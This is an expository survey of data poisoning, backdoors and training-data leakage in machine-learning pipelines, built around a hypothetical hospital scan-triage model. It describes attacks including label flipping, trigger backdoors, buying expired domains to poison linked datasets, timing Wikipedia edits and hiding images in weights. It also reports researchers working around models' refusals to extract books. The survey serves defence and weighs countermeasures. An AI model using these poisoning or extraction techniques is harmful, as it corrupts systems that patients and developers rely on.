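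Cesarano and Monperrus also explain why trained models are harder to verify than ordinary software. An independent party can often rebuild a program from its source code and compare hashes, but large training runs produce slightly different weights each time, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. They suggest repeating the steps that give identical results, such as data cleaning, and finding other evidence about the training itself. The hospital group could have different staff rerun its cleaning job on a second computer and compare the two roots. This would expose tampering in the first run, but not a fault in the approved cleaning code, because both runs would reproduce it.

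### Forty-eight wrong labels

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested how much damage a few wrong labels could do without affecting the overall score. He trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne. About 8,100 were of cars and only 260 of trucks. The network learned from spectrograms, which show how the strength of each pitch changes over time. When trained on clean data, it classified 87.6 per cent of the test recordings correctly.

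Dahme assumed an attacker with write access to some unsigned stage of the pipeline, such as a dishonest insider or a compromised labelling firm. In the first attack, he relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5 per cent of the dataset, as cars. The retrained network mistook 95.7 per cent of the test trucks for cars, averaged over three runs, but its overall accuracy was still 87.6 per cent. In the second attack, he also stamped a white square, intended as a trigger, on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks. The network then mistook 94.9 per cent of trucks for cars whether or not they had the square.

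Overall accuracy did not reveal either attack because trucks are rare. If an attack harms only one class, overall accuracy can fall by at most that class's share of the test set, which is about three percentage points for trucks. The hospital's test set has the same problem because it contains only three collapsed lungs.

This limit follows from simple arithmetic, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the 95.7 per cent figure makes it seem. The reported percentages fit a test set with only 39 trucks. A program that always answered "car" would have scored about 84 per cent, so the clean network was barely better than that. If the clean network had recognised most of the trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by more than two points. Accuracy did not change, so either the clean network was already misclassifying many trucks or results on other vehicles happened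 to improve.

Dahme lists six unsigned stages where someone could tamper: the recordings, the label files, the list of spectrogram files and their labels, the code that makes the spectrograms, the split into training and test sets, and the saved model. The label files, the list and the split are the easiest places to relabel trucks. An attacker could most easily insert a backdoor through the recordings, the list, the spectrogram code or the saved model.

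He also judged which checks would catch each attack:

| Check | Relabelled trucks | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No |
| Accuracy for each class | Yes | No |
| Hashes of label files | Yes | Partly |
| Hashes of spectrogram files | Yes | Yes |
| Signed output from every stage | Yes | Yes |
| Search for unusual features | Partly | Yes |
| People looking at spectrograms | Partly | Yes |

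Two of these judgements do not fit the experiment. Relabelling does not change the spectrogram files, so hashes of those files cannot reveal it. Measuring accuracy for each class would have exposed this backdoor, because the network failed on ordinary trucks too, but it would miss a backdoor that affected only stamped trucks, as intended.

Dahme proposes that every stage sign its output before the next stage reads it, with a hash tree over the finished dataset. This would reveal changes made to the labels after the labelling firm signed them, but not false labels that the firm signed itself. The hospital group should therefore also measure accuracy separately for each important condition, which takes little extra work. The test set would need many more than three cases of collapsed lung to give a useful estimate for that condition.

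### Screening the contents

Screening means examining the records themselves for signs of poisoning. The NSA recommends using software to flag statistically unusual records before training. This works best when the poison looks odd, as a white square does.

Even a good screen raises many false alarms when poisoned data is rare. Suppose 250 of a million scans are poisoned, and the screen flags 99 per cent of the poisoned scans and 1 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag about 10,250 scans, of which about one in 41 is poisoned, and miss two or three poisoned ones. The group could discard every flagged scan, but it might then lose examples of rare illnesses, which unusual scans often show.

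People do not screen data reliably either. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images that were correctly labelled and only slightly altered.

Han and colleagues' own method starts with a small set of images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Software compares every other training image with this set and flags those that most resemble the poisoned examples. In tests on small photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. Someone has to find a few poisoned images first, so the method is most useful once an investigation is under way. Nobody has shown that it works as well on chest scans.

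Screening text for a language model is harder still, because passages that look harmless can have harmful effects. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers would not want.

NSA also suggests watching the finished model. Gradual changes in its performance probably mean that conditions have changed, such as a hospital buying new scanners, while abrupt changes more likely mean an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses it, and an insider can poison the data slowly. NSA's advice to outnumber bad examples with good ones is also risky, given Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

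### How many changes can a model withstand?

If the group can't find every poisoned scan, it can train the model so that a small number of them cannot change its answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by training many sub-models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote among their predictions.

A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice using only that example's content, so changing one example cannot move the others to different slices. Each sub-model learns from one slice. When a new scan arrives, all the sub-models classify it, and the system returns the most common answer.

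Suppose the hospital group trains 1,000 sub-models on about 1,000 scans each, and a new patient's scan gets 700 votes for "urgent" and 300 for "not urgent". In the worst case, one bad training scan gives an attacker full control of the sub-model trained on it. Each switched vote narrows the 400-vote gap by two, so the attacker must switch at least 200 votes to force a tie.

Rewriting a scan can affect two sub-models, because the altered scan may be assigned to a different slice, so that one sub-model loses the original and another gains the altered version. An account that can rewrite at most 90 scans can therefore affect at most 180 sub-models. Even if all 180 had voted "urgent" and switched, the vote would still be 520 to 480 for "urgent".

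In general, if the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2

added or removed examples, rounded down. (The 1 allows for a tie that goes to the runner-up.) For 700 votes to 300 this gives 199, or 99 rewritten scans. It doesn't matter how cleverly the attacker chooses them. The guarantee also covers backdoors. If sub-models trained on clean data would have voted 700 to 300 for "urgent" on a scan with a white square, 90 rewritten training scans cannot reverse that result.

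The group can use this to choose a limit on permissions, but the limit has to cover all unreviewed changes to the training set combined. Two accounts that each rewrite 90 scans could together affect 360 sub-models, more than enough to reverse the vote. The guarantee also differs from patient to patient. If the vote is 510 to 490, the result is safe against only nine additions or removals, or four rewritten scans.

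### What does the voting cost?

Each sub-model sees little data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi divided the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and got 70 per cent accuracy with 50 slices and 45 per cent with 1,000. With 50 slices, at least half of the test pictures were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so if up to nine training examples were added or removed. With 1,000 slices, fewer than half were classified correctly with any guarantee.

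The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, as at the labelling firm, because all the sub-models can then learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled pictures. Only the labels need to be divided into slices. With 1,000 slices, this version was 89 per cent accurate, and its answers on at least half of the test pictures would stay correct even if an attacker changed 392 training labels.

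The number of slices depends on how much data the task needs. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a usable scan model needs 50,000 scans, the hospital's million scans will support only 20 slices, and even a unanimous vote would be safe against only nine additions or removals. Rare conditions are affected most, because each slice contains few examples of them. If three scans in 1,000 show a collapsed lung, a slice of 1,000 scans has only about three.

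Computing time is less of a problem for small models. Wang and Feizi used smaller networks for the slices and trained 16 of them in 2.9 hours, while one large network took 5.3 hours. But in the slower of two settings, the 16 networks took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, compared with 15 seconds for the single network.

Researchers have since improved the guarantees. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let the slices overlap, which raised the share of test pictures with a guarantee by up to about five percentage points without reducing accuracy. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every sub-model chooses between the two leading answers, so sub-models that first voted for another answer still affect the result.

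Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many wrong labels it takes to change each sub-model's answer, instead of assuming that one is enough. With this method, in the median case on CIFAR-10, ten slices could withstand up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels than 1,000 slices. Using ten slices would suit the hospital, since each sub-model could learn from 100,000 scans. However, the result is for idealised, infinitely wide networks and covers only changes to labels.

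In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples to make them choose a different valid tool call. On a single graphics processor, response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. The guarantee covers only poisoning of the fine-tuning data, not of the text that the original model learned from.

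Voting among sub-models may not have much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the sub-models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

### Returning to clean data

Suppose the hospital group learns in June that someone stole a labeller's password in March. It first has to find every model trained on the affected labels. This is easy if each training run recorded the root of the dataset it used, and may be impossible otherwise. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a public image collection. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, nobody could list all the models derived from it.

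The group also needs to know when the data was first corrupted. The log shows when the labeller's account began to be used differently, for example at night. If the harm is visible in the model's behaviour, investigators can instead retrain on a version from halfway through the period, test the model for the fault, and keep halving the interval. With 365 daily versions, this takes about nine training runs. This method does not work for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

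If someone uses a stolen account to change the labels on medical scans, the group that maintains the data should restore the last version from before the theft, because later versions may also contain bad labels. It should then reapply later changes from accounts it still trusts. A second labeller can redo the stolen account's work. The group must also avoid restoring scans that it has since deleted at a patient's request.

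Keeping enough old versions of the labels is cheap. If each label record is 100 bytes, daily full copies of a million labels take up 36.5 gigabytes after a year. Storing that much at two US cents per gigabyte a month costs about 73 cents a month. The scans do not need daily copies if nobody can alter them.

The group should then retrain from weights that predate the bad labels. Continuing to train the existing model on clean data would be quicker, but it is risky. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, three stages of clean training hardly weakened a backdoor. Whether language models that become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning can reliably recover is largely unexplored, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026).

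A group that uses voting can avoid some of this work, because it has to retrain at most 180 of its 1,000 sub-models to restore 90 rewritten scans.

Until the new model is ready, the hospitals can go back to an older one that was not trained on the bad labels. They also need the image-processing code and settings that went with it, because the old model may give wrong answers on scans in a different format. If no older model is safe, they have to withdraw the system, and radiologists will read scans in the order they arrive.

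Fixing the model does not help patients whose scans it has already misjudged. The hospitals need a record of which model version sorted each scan, so that radiologists can start with the unread scans that the bad model marked "not urgent".

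## Do the limits still hold once a model has been trained?

The hospital group's store checks a data scientist's permissions when they request a scan, but it doesn't check a radiologist's permissions when they use the trained model on a new patient. The model is a separate file of weights with its own permissions, so the radiologist can use it without having access to any of the million scans it was trained on. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Permissioned LLMs* that an organisation's access controls "can completely break down" when one language model, fine-tuned on data from separate departments, answers people with different access rights.

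How much this matters depends on what people can get out of the model. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, give the example of Bob, an employee who isn't allowed to read personnel files. If his company fine-tunes a writing assistant on those files, Bob could learn the company's pay policies in paraphrase, perhaps without trying. The hospital's model reveals far less because it outputs only "urgent" or "not urgent", perhaps with a probability.

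### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt does not prove that the text is absent. In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens of its training text and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough that an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

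In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early language model, including some that contained people's names and phone numbers. Later estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). These are averages for particular models, datasets and methods.

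*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with only a customer's access to a commercial model can sometimes recover almost all of a book. In August and September 2025, the researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Anthropic and OpenAI models refused at first, and the researchers had to work around this. Newer models have since replaced all four.

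These were the best results from Ahmed and colleagues, who tried eleven books still in copyright and recovered 10 per cent or less in most attempts. A bestseller also appears many times on the web, whereas a patient's letter may appear only once in a training set.

Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper argues that nobody should rely on this figure, because it counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also summarised the text the model was supposed to recall. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

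Much of what models repeat from their training data is harmless. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that the longest matches in open models were largely software licences, coding exercises and other stock text.

### Was this patient in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has all or part of a record uses a model's behaviour to work out whether the model was trained on that record. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on. Some records are easy for any model, though, so the attacker compares the model's confidence with that of reference models, ideally some trained with the record and some without it.

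Researchers often summarise the attack's success as an AUC, the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. If confidence follows a bell curve in both groups of models, then

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those from models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is 0.76 when the averages differ by 1 and 0.98 when they differ by 3.

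Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, applied this formula to seven medical datasets, training 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients. Attacks did little better than guessing on the dataset as a whole, but were almost perfect for a few patients. An average can hide such patients. If 10,000 of a million patients had an AUC of 1 and everyone else had 0.5, the mean would be 0.505.

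Larger models exposed more people. In a set of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to one in ten with the largest. Unusual records were also more exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained only to classify breast density.

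Developers can reduce the risk by choosing a simpler model. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on top of a ready-made model for chest X-rays. Attacks on a simple linear classifier had an AUC of 0.694, compared with 0.907 for a larger one that was no better at diagnosis. When the attacker accepted false alarms for 0.1 per cent of non-members, the attack caught 2.9 per cent of members with the linear classifier and 12.4 per cent with the larger one. (The ready-made model had already seen X-rays from the same collection, so these figures may be on the high side.)

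An attacker can trust an alarm less when fewer of the people being checked are members. With the larger classifier, 99 per cent of alarms are correct if half of the people are members, but only about 11 per cent are correct if one in a thousand is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that the attack is a genuine threat only if it is almost never wrong and the data meets strict conditions. How much membership reveals also depends on the dataset's subject. Being among a million general chest scans reveals little, but being in a dataset of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis.

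It is hard to detect whether a single document was in a language model's training data. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested attacks on models of up to 1 billion parameters and found AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after adding one document, chosen by coin toss, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the result with the original model, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this comparison identified 3.8 per cent of the documents that had been added once, or 31.4 per cent with the best calibration.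 No real attacker would have such a closely matched model for comparison.

Repetition made detection much easier. The comparison began to detect most members somewhere between four and eight exposures. Pooling documents also helped. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been used. A hospital could therefore find it much easier to show that a developer had trained a model on its archive than on one patient's letter.

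### Compromised training software

The attacks described so far rely on what a model happens to retain. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who tampers with the training software can make the model retain much more. The altered software hid training images in the model's weights, and the model still performed its task. Anyone who knew the method could recover near-perfect copies from the model, even after its owner had compressed or fine-tuned it. When the team gave people the software to use, 93.3 per cent did not notice the malicious code.

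Staff at secure research environments may approve a trained model for release. If someone has tampered with the training software to hide scans in the model, releasing the model also releases those scans.

A model's size limits how much training data it can leak. A model with 100 million weights of four bytes each takes up 400 megabytes, so it could hold at most 40 of the hospital's 10-megabyte scans at full size. It could hold many more if the software compressed them first.

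### Who may use the model?

A cautious organisation could treat a model as a copy of all its training data. Bhatt and colleagues propose doing this for fine-tuned language models, so that a person may use a model only if they are allowed to read every document used to fine-tune it.

Suppose dataset A is open to Ana, Ben and Chen, dataset B to Ben and Chen, and dataset C to Chen and Dev. Chen is the only person on all three lists, so only Chen may use a model trained on all three. Adding a dataset can shorten the list of users but never lengthen it.

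Official guidance is similar but less strict. NIST SP 800-218A (Booth et al.) recommends, with medium priority, that developers track models trained on sensitive data and decide whether to restrict use of those models to people already cleared for that data (PS.3.2 R2). The May 2025 joint guidance from NSA and its partners advises generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input data.

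The strict rule, which requires access to every training dataset, leaves few people able to use a model trained on many datasets. If each dataset is open to a random 90 per cent of staff, 12 per cent of them may use a model trained on 20 datasets, and 0.5 per cent may use one trained on 50. In the hospital group, no radiologist has access to the scans of every hospital, so the rule would ban the model's intended users. The rule also restricts a classifier that outputs one word as tightly as a copy of the archive, even though the classifier reveals much less.

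Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the data and the users together. Their method takes each existing access list as a possible group of users and finds all the documents that everyone in the group may read. It then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents, and picks the option with the most user–document pairs. If A, B and C each count as one document, the options are:

| Training data | Permitted users | Pairs |
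|---|---|---|
| A | Ana, Ben, Chen | 3 |
| A and B | Ben, Chen | 4 |
| C | Chen, Dev | 2 |

The method would train a model on A and B and give it to Ben and Chen. Ana and Dev would not get to use the model, and it would learn nothing from C. Microsoft, where Bhatt and colleagues work, uses an early version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product that fine-tunes models on a customer's own documents.

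### Separate models and removable modules

The company could train a separate model for each group of users, but with ten datasets it might need as many as 1,023 models, one for each possible combination. It could instead train one module per dataset, ten in total, and combine the modules when someone uses the model.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an extra module on private data, leaving the public part unchanged. A router then selects which modules process each piece of text. Removing a module removes the influence of its dataset, unless the same data is also in another module. Ana's requests could run with module A, Ben's with A and B, and Chen's with all three. The company could then return to ordinary access control, with a program checking which modules each person may use.

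In a test with public data and three further datasets, the modular model scored an average of 47.8 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the computing of the modular model. With equal computing and half the data, it scored 46.3. Adding seven modules increased the model's size from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion.

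People who are allowed to use a module can still extract some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents from its training data, and it reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly. A model that had never seen these documents reproduced 0.1 per cent, presumably because some texts are easy to predict. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module with differential privacy.

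Dividing up a model is much harder after it has been trained on all the data. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separating restricted knowledge from general ability is nearly impossible without making the model worse.

Jayaraman and colleagues also divide the data before training. They fine-tune on each domain's data, such as finance or healthcare, so that the answers follow the organisation's permissions. It is simpler to give a single model the access rules, but the model can make mistakes about who may know what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested several ways of getting language models to follow access rules and found that the models still answered some questions they should have refused, and refused some they should have answered. For data that must stay secret, it is safer not to load the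 module trained on it.

### Checking a model before release

DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advises staff at secure research environments to attack a model themselves before they release it, because they cannot find patients' details by inspecting its weights.

For this they need records that the researchers have never had. The hospital group could hold back the scans of 10,000 patients, then compare the model's confidence on them with its confidence on the scans of 10,000 patients from the training set. If an attack can tell the two sets of patients apart, the hospital group could train a simpler model or refuse to release this one. The results should cover individual patients as well as the average, as Knolle and colleagues recommend. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) offers similar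 tests for models trained on health records, including some that help to distinguish memorising a patient from learning a general medical pattern.

DARE UK also recommends "safe wrappers" (software that helps researchers avoid risky training settings) and limits on how many queries users can make after release. Query limits do little against simple membership inference, because the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied needs only one query about the target record. Query limits also work only if the model stays on a server that the organisation controls, since nobody can count queries to a downloaded copy.

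A model can pass all these tests and still leak, because the attacks measure how the model behaves and could easily miss images that compromised software has hidden in its weights. The staff would also have to check the training code and keep a copy of it for later audits.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models. A training method has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such choice,

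P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. The training job usually provides this privacy by capping each record's effect on every update and adding random noise.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let D include a certain scan, let D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's chance of catching a real member, and the one on the right is the false-alarm rate:

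share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, any attack identifies at most 2.7 per cent of members. With ε = 3, the limit rises to 20 per cent. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit far above 100 per cent, so it no longer constrains the attacker at this false-alarm rate.

The guarantee covers whatever counts as one record. If each scan is a record and a patient has five, the patient's effective ε is five times the ε per scan. An ε of 1 per scan then gives the patient no useful limit at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Knolle and colleagues found in practice that, at ε = 1, attacks on some patients with several records exceeded the limit for a single record. They conclude that full protection requires treating all of a patient's records as one. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the problem is harder for companies, because details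 of a business plan may appear in hundreds of documents. Protecting them all as one record would require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

The loss in accuracy varies widely. In 2022 De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with ε = 8, when ordinary networks exceeded 95 per cent. The loss was smaller when they started from a model already trained on other images, reaching 86.7 per cent on ImageNet, 4.3 points below the best ordinary result at the time. Language models seem to lose more. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with ε = 2 and described it as about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

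Ziller, Mueller and colleagues found in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* that even a very large ε can prevent attackers from reconstructing medical training images, with a negligible loss of performance. Preventing reconstruction is a weaker aim than hiding who was in the dataset. Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that strong guarantees need not reduce overall accuracy much, but they expect some trade-off for rare diseases, because a model has to learn from unusual patients to recognise others like them. The hospital group's separate accuracy figures for conditions such as collapsed lungs would show whether the added noise reduces accuracy too much.

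### What does deletion do to a trained model?

If the hospital group deletes a patient's scan from its store, any model already trained on the scan stays the same. NSA's advice on secure deletion is about erasing the drives that held the data, so an organisation could follow it fully and still be using a model trained on the deleted data.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the scan. This may take hours for a small classifier, but for a large language model it can take months and be very expensive. Models built in parts are easier to correct. If the group uses voting sub-models, it has to retrain only the one trained on the scan. If it uses a modular model and an owner withdraws a whole dataset, the group can remove that dataset's module without retraining, but deleting a single record still requires retraining the module.

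Machine unlearning methods try to adjust the weights so the model behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular record. They take less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. A filter that blocks certain answers takes even less computation but leaves the memorised text in the weights.

Waiting for a model to forget its training data is unreliable. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents from early in the training stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by its end. But 89 per cent of the remaining average effect survived when the team then put the model through the full official process for turning it into a chatbot.

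If a model was trained with differential privacy, deleting a single record matters less, because training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that record. This is true only if the privacy parameter ε is small, and it does not apply when a hospital withdraws 100,000 scans at once.

For the scan-sorting model, the group could leave deleted scans out of the next scheduled retraining and then withdraw the old model, including its backups and the copies at each hospital. Until the group withdraws the old model, the deleted scans still affect how it sorts other patients' scans.

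## What if the data comes from outside the organisation?

The hospital group's permission table controls who can change scans and labels in the group's own store. It has no effect on people who handled the data earlier. If the group downloads a public collection of scans or hires a labelling firm, people outside the group will have had write access before it receives the data, and the group cannot close most of their accounts.

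| Source | Who can write before the data arrives | What the group can check on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | The site's owner, anyone who can post there, and whoever takes over the site later | Format, language, duplicates, agreement with other sites |
| Downloaded dataset | The publisher and, if the dataset is a list of links, the owner of every linked site | The publisher's hashes or signature; a sample of records |
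| Labelling contractor | The firm's labellers, managers and system administrators | The firm's signature; its labels on scans the group has already diagnosed |
| User feedback | Every user, and anyone with a user's password | Which account sent it, how much that account sends, whether other users agree |
| Text written by another model | Whoever trained the model, runs it or writes its prompts | Which model and version wrote it; the facts in a sample |

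NSA advises checking outside data before storing it, keeping suspicious data out of the store, and signing the rest on arrival. If the organisation later finds a bad label, it can use the signature to tell whether the label was already wrong on arrival or someone changed it afterwards.

### Datasets made of links

Publishers of many large image datasets release only a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original websites. LAION-5B lists five billion images this way. Hosting them would take several hundred terabytes of storage and could raise copyright and privacy problems.

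Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an outsider could tamper with a dataset published as a list of image addresses and captions. If a website's owner stops renewing its domain name, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher saw one picture and later users see another.

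"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60, which is about 41,000 pictures in the first dataset or 75,000 in the second.

The attacker cannot rewrite the captions, so only pictures with suitable captions are useful. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 such pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The domains hosting those pictures cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered dataset gave a chosen photograph the wrong label in 60 per cent of cases. In a second version, the attack made an image-safety filter flag a chosen photograph more than 90 per cent of the time.

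People were still downloading these datasets years after their release. The team bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain's new owner had replaced the original pictures, but only with advertisements.

### What can a published hash do?

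Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers list a hash of each picture beside its web address. The user's software hashes each downloaded picture and discards any that do not match. Six datasets adopted this: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they received, but users have to turn the check on.

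MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC still came out without hashes after the first version of the paper. Published hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of faces, FaceScrub and PubFig, had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each collection used them.

A hash check rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of CC3M, with 3.3 million pictures. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62 per cent of the available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless. COYO-700M uses a "perceptual" hash instead, which tolerates small changes to a picture. Attackers can get around this by designing a poisoned picture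 with the same perceptual hash as the original.

A hash also does not help if it was computed from a bad copy. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its pictures for less than $1,000. A hash computed that day might match an attacker's replacement, so a publisher should hash each picture when first downloading it, although this does not help if the picture was already poisoned by then.

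The hospital group can avoid some of these problems by downloading a public collection once, checking a sample, and training only on its own signed copy.

### Pages that strangers can edit

Attackers can tamper with some websites without buying anything. Developers train on copies of Wikipedia that the site publishes twice a month. Volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit stays in the copy if the copying software reaches the article before they do. The software works through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles, ignoring the bans that so much vandalism would provoke.

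"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggests that Wikipedia hold back each downloadable copy of its articles for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The paper estimates that editors reverse about 90 per cent of bad edits within a day, compared with 50 per cent within five minutes.

Comment sections let strangers add text to many more sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether planted comments would reach a language model's training data. To avoid harming real sites, they put the comments into archived copies of web pages and ran software that developers use to prepare training text. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The software extracted 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and its filters then kept 5.5 per cent of the pages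 that contained them. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, and 250 were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 pages, if the sites accepted the comments and the developer's software collected every page.

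Graf and colleagues also trained small language models on text with planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over another. The models picked up the opinions, but further training on clean conversations weakened them. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Planted opinions may therefore fade more easily than Hu and colleagues' backdoors.

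### Do filters catch the poison?

The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most of the poisoned pages, but they also removed most other pages. They kept 7.2 per cent of pages with ordinary comments, not much more than the 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments. Such filters select for well-written English, which an attacker can produce.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested filters on material that opponents of AI already feed to the programs that collect training data. One service, Poison Fountain, supplies computer code that looks normal, but Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its samples. A public set of filters for code kept 93.6 per cent of the samples, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code.

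They also tested "tarpits", which trap web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Filters kept only 16.4 per cent of the generated text at first. When the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, the figure rose to 91.9 per cent.

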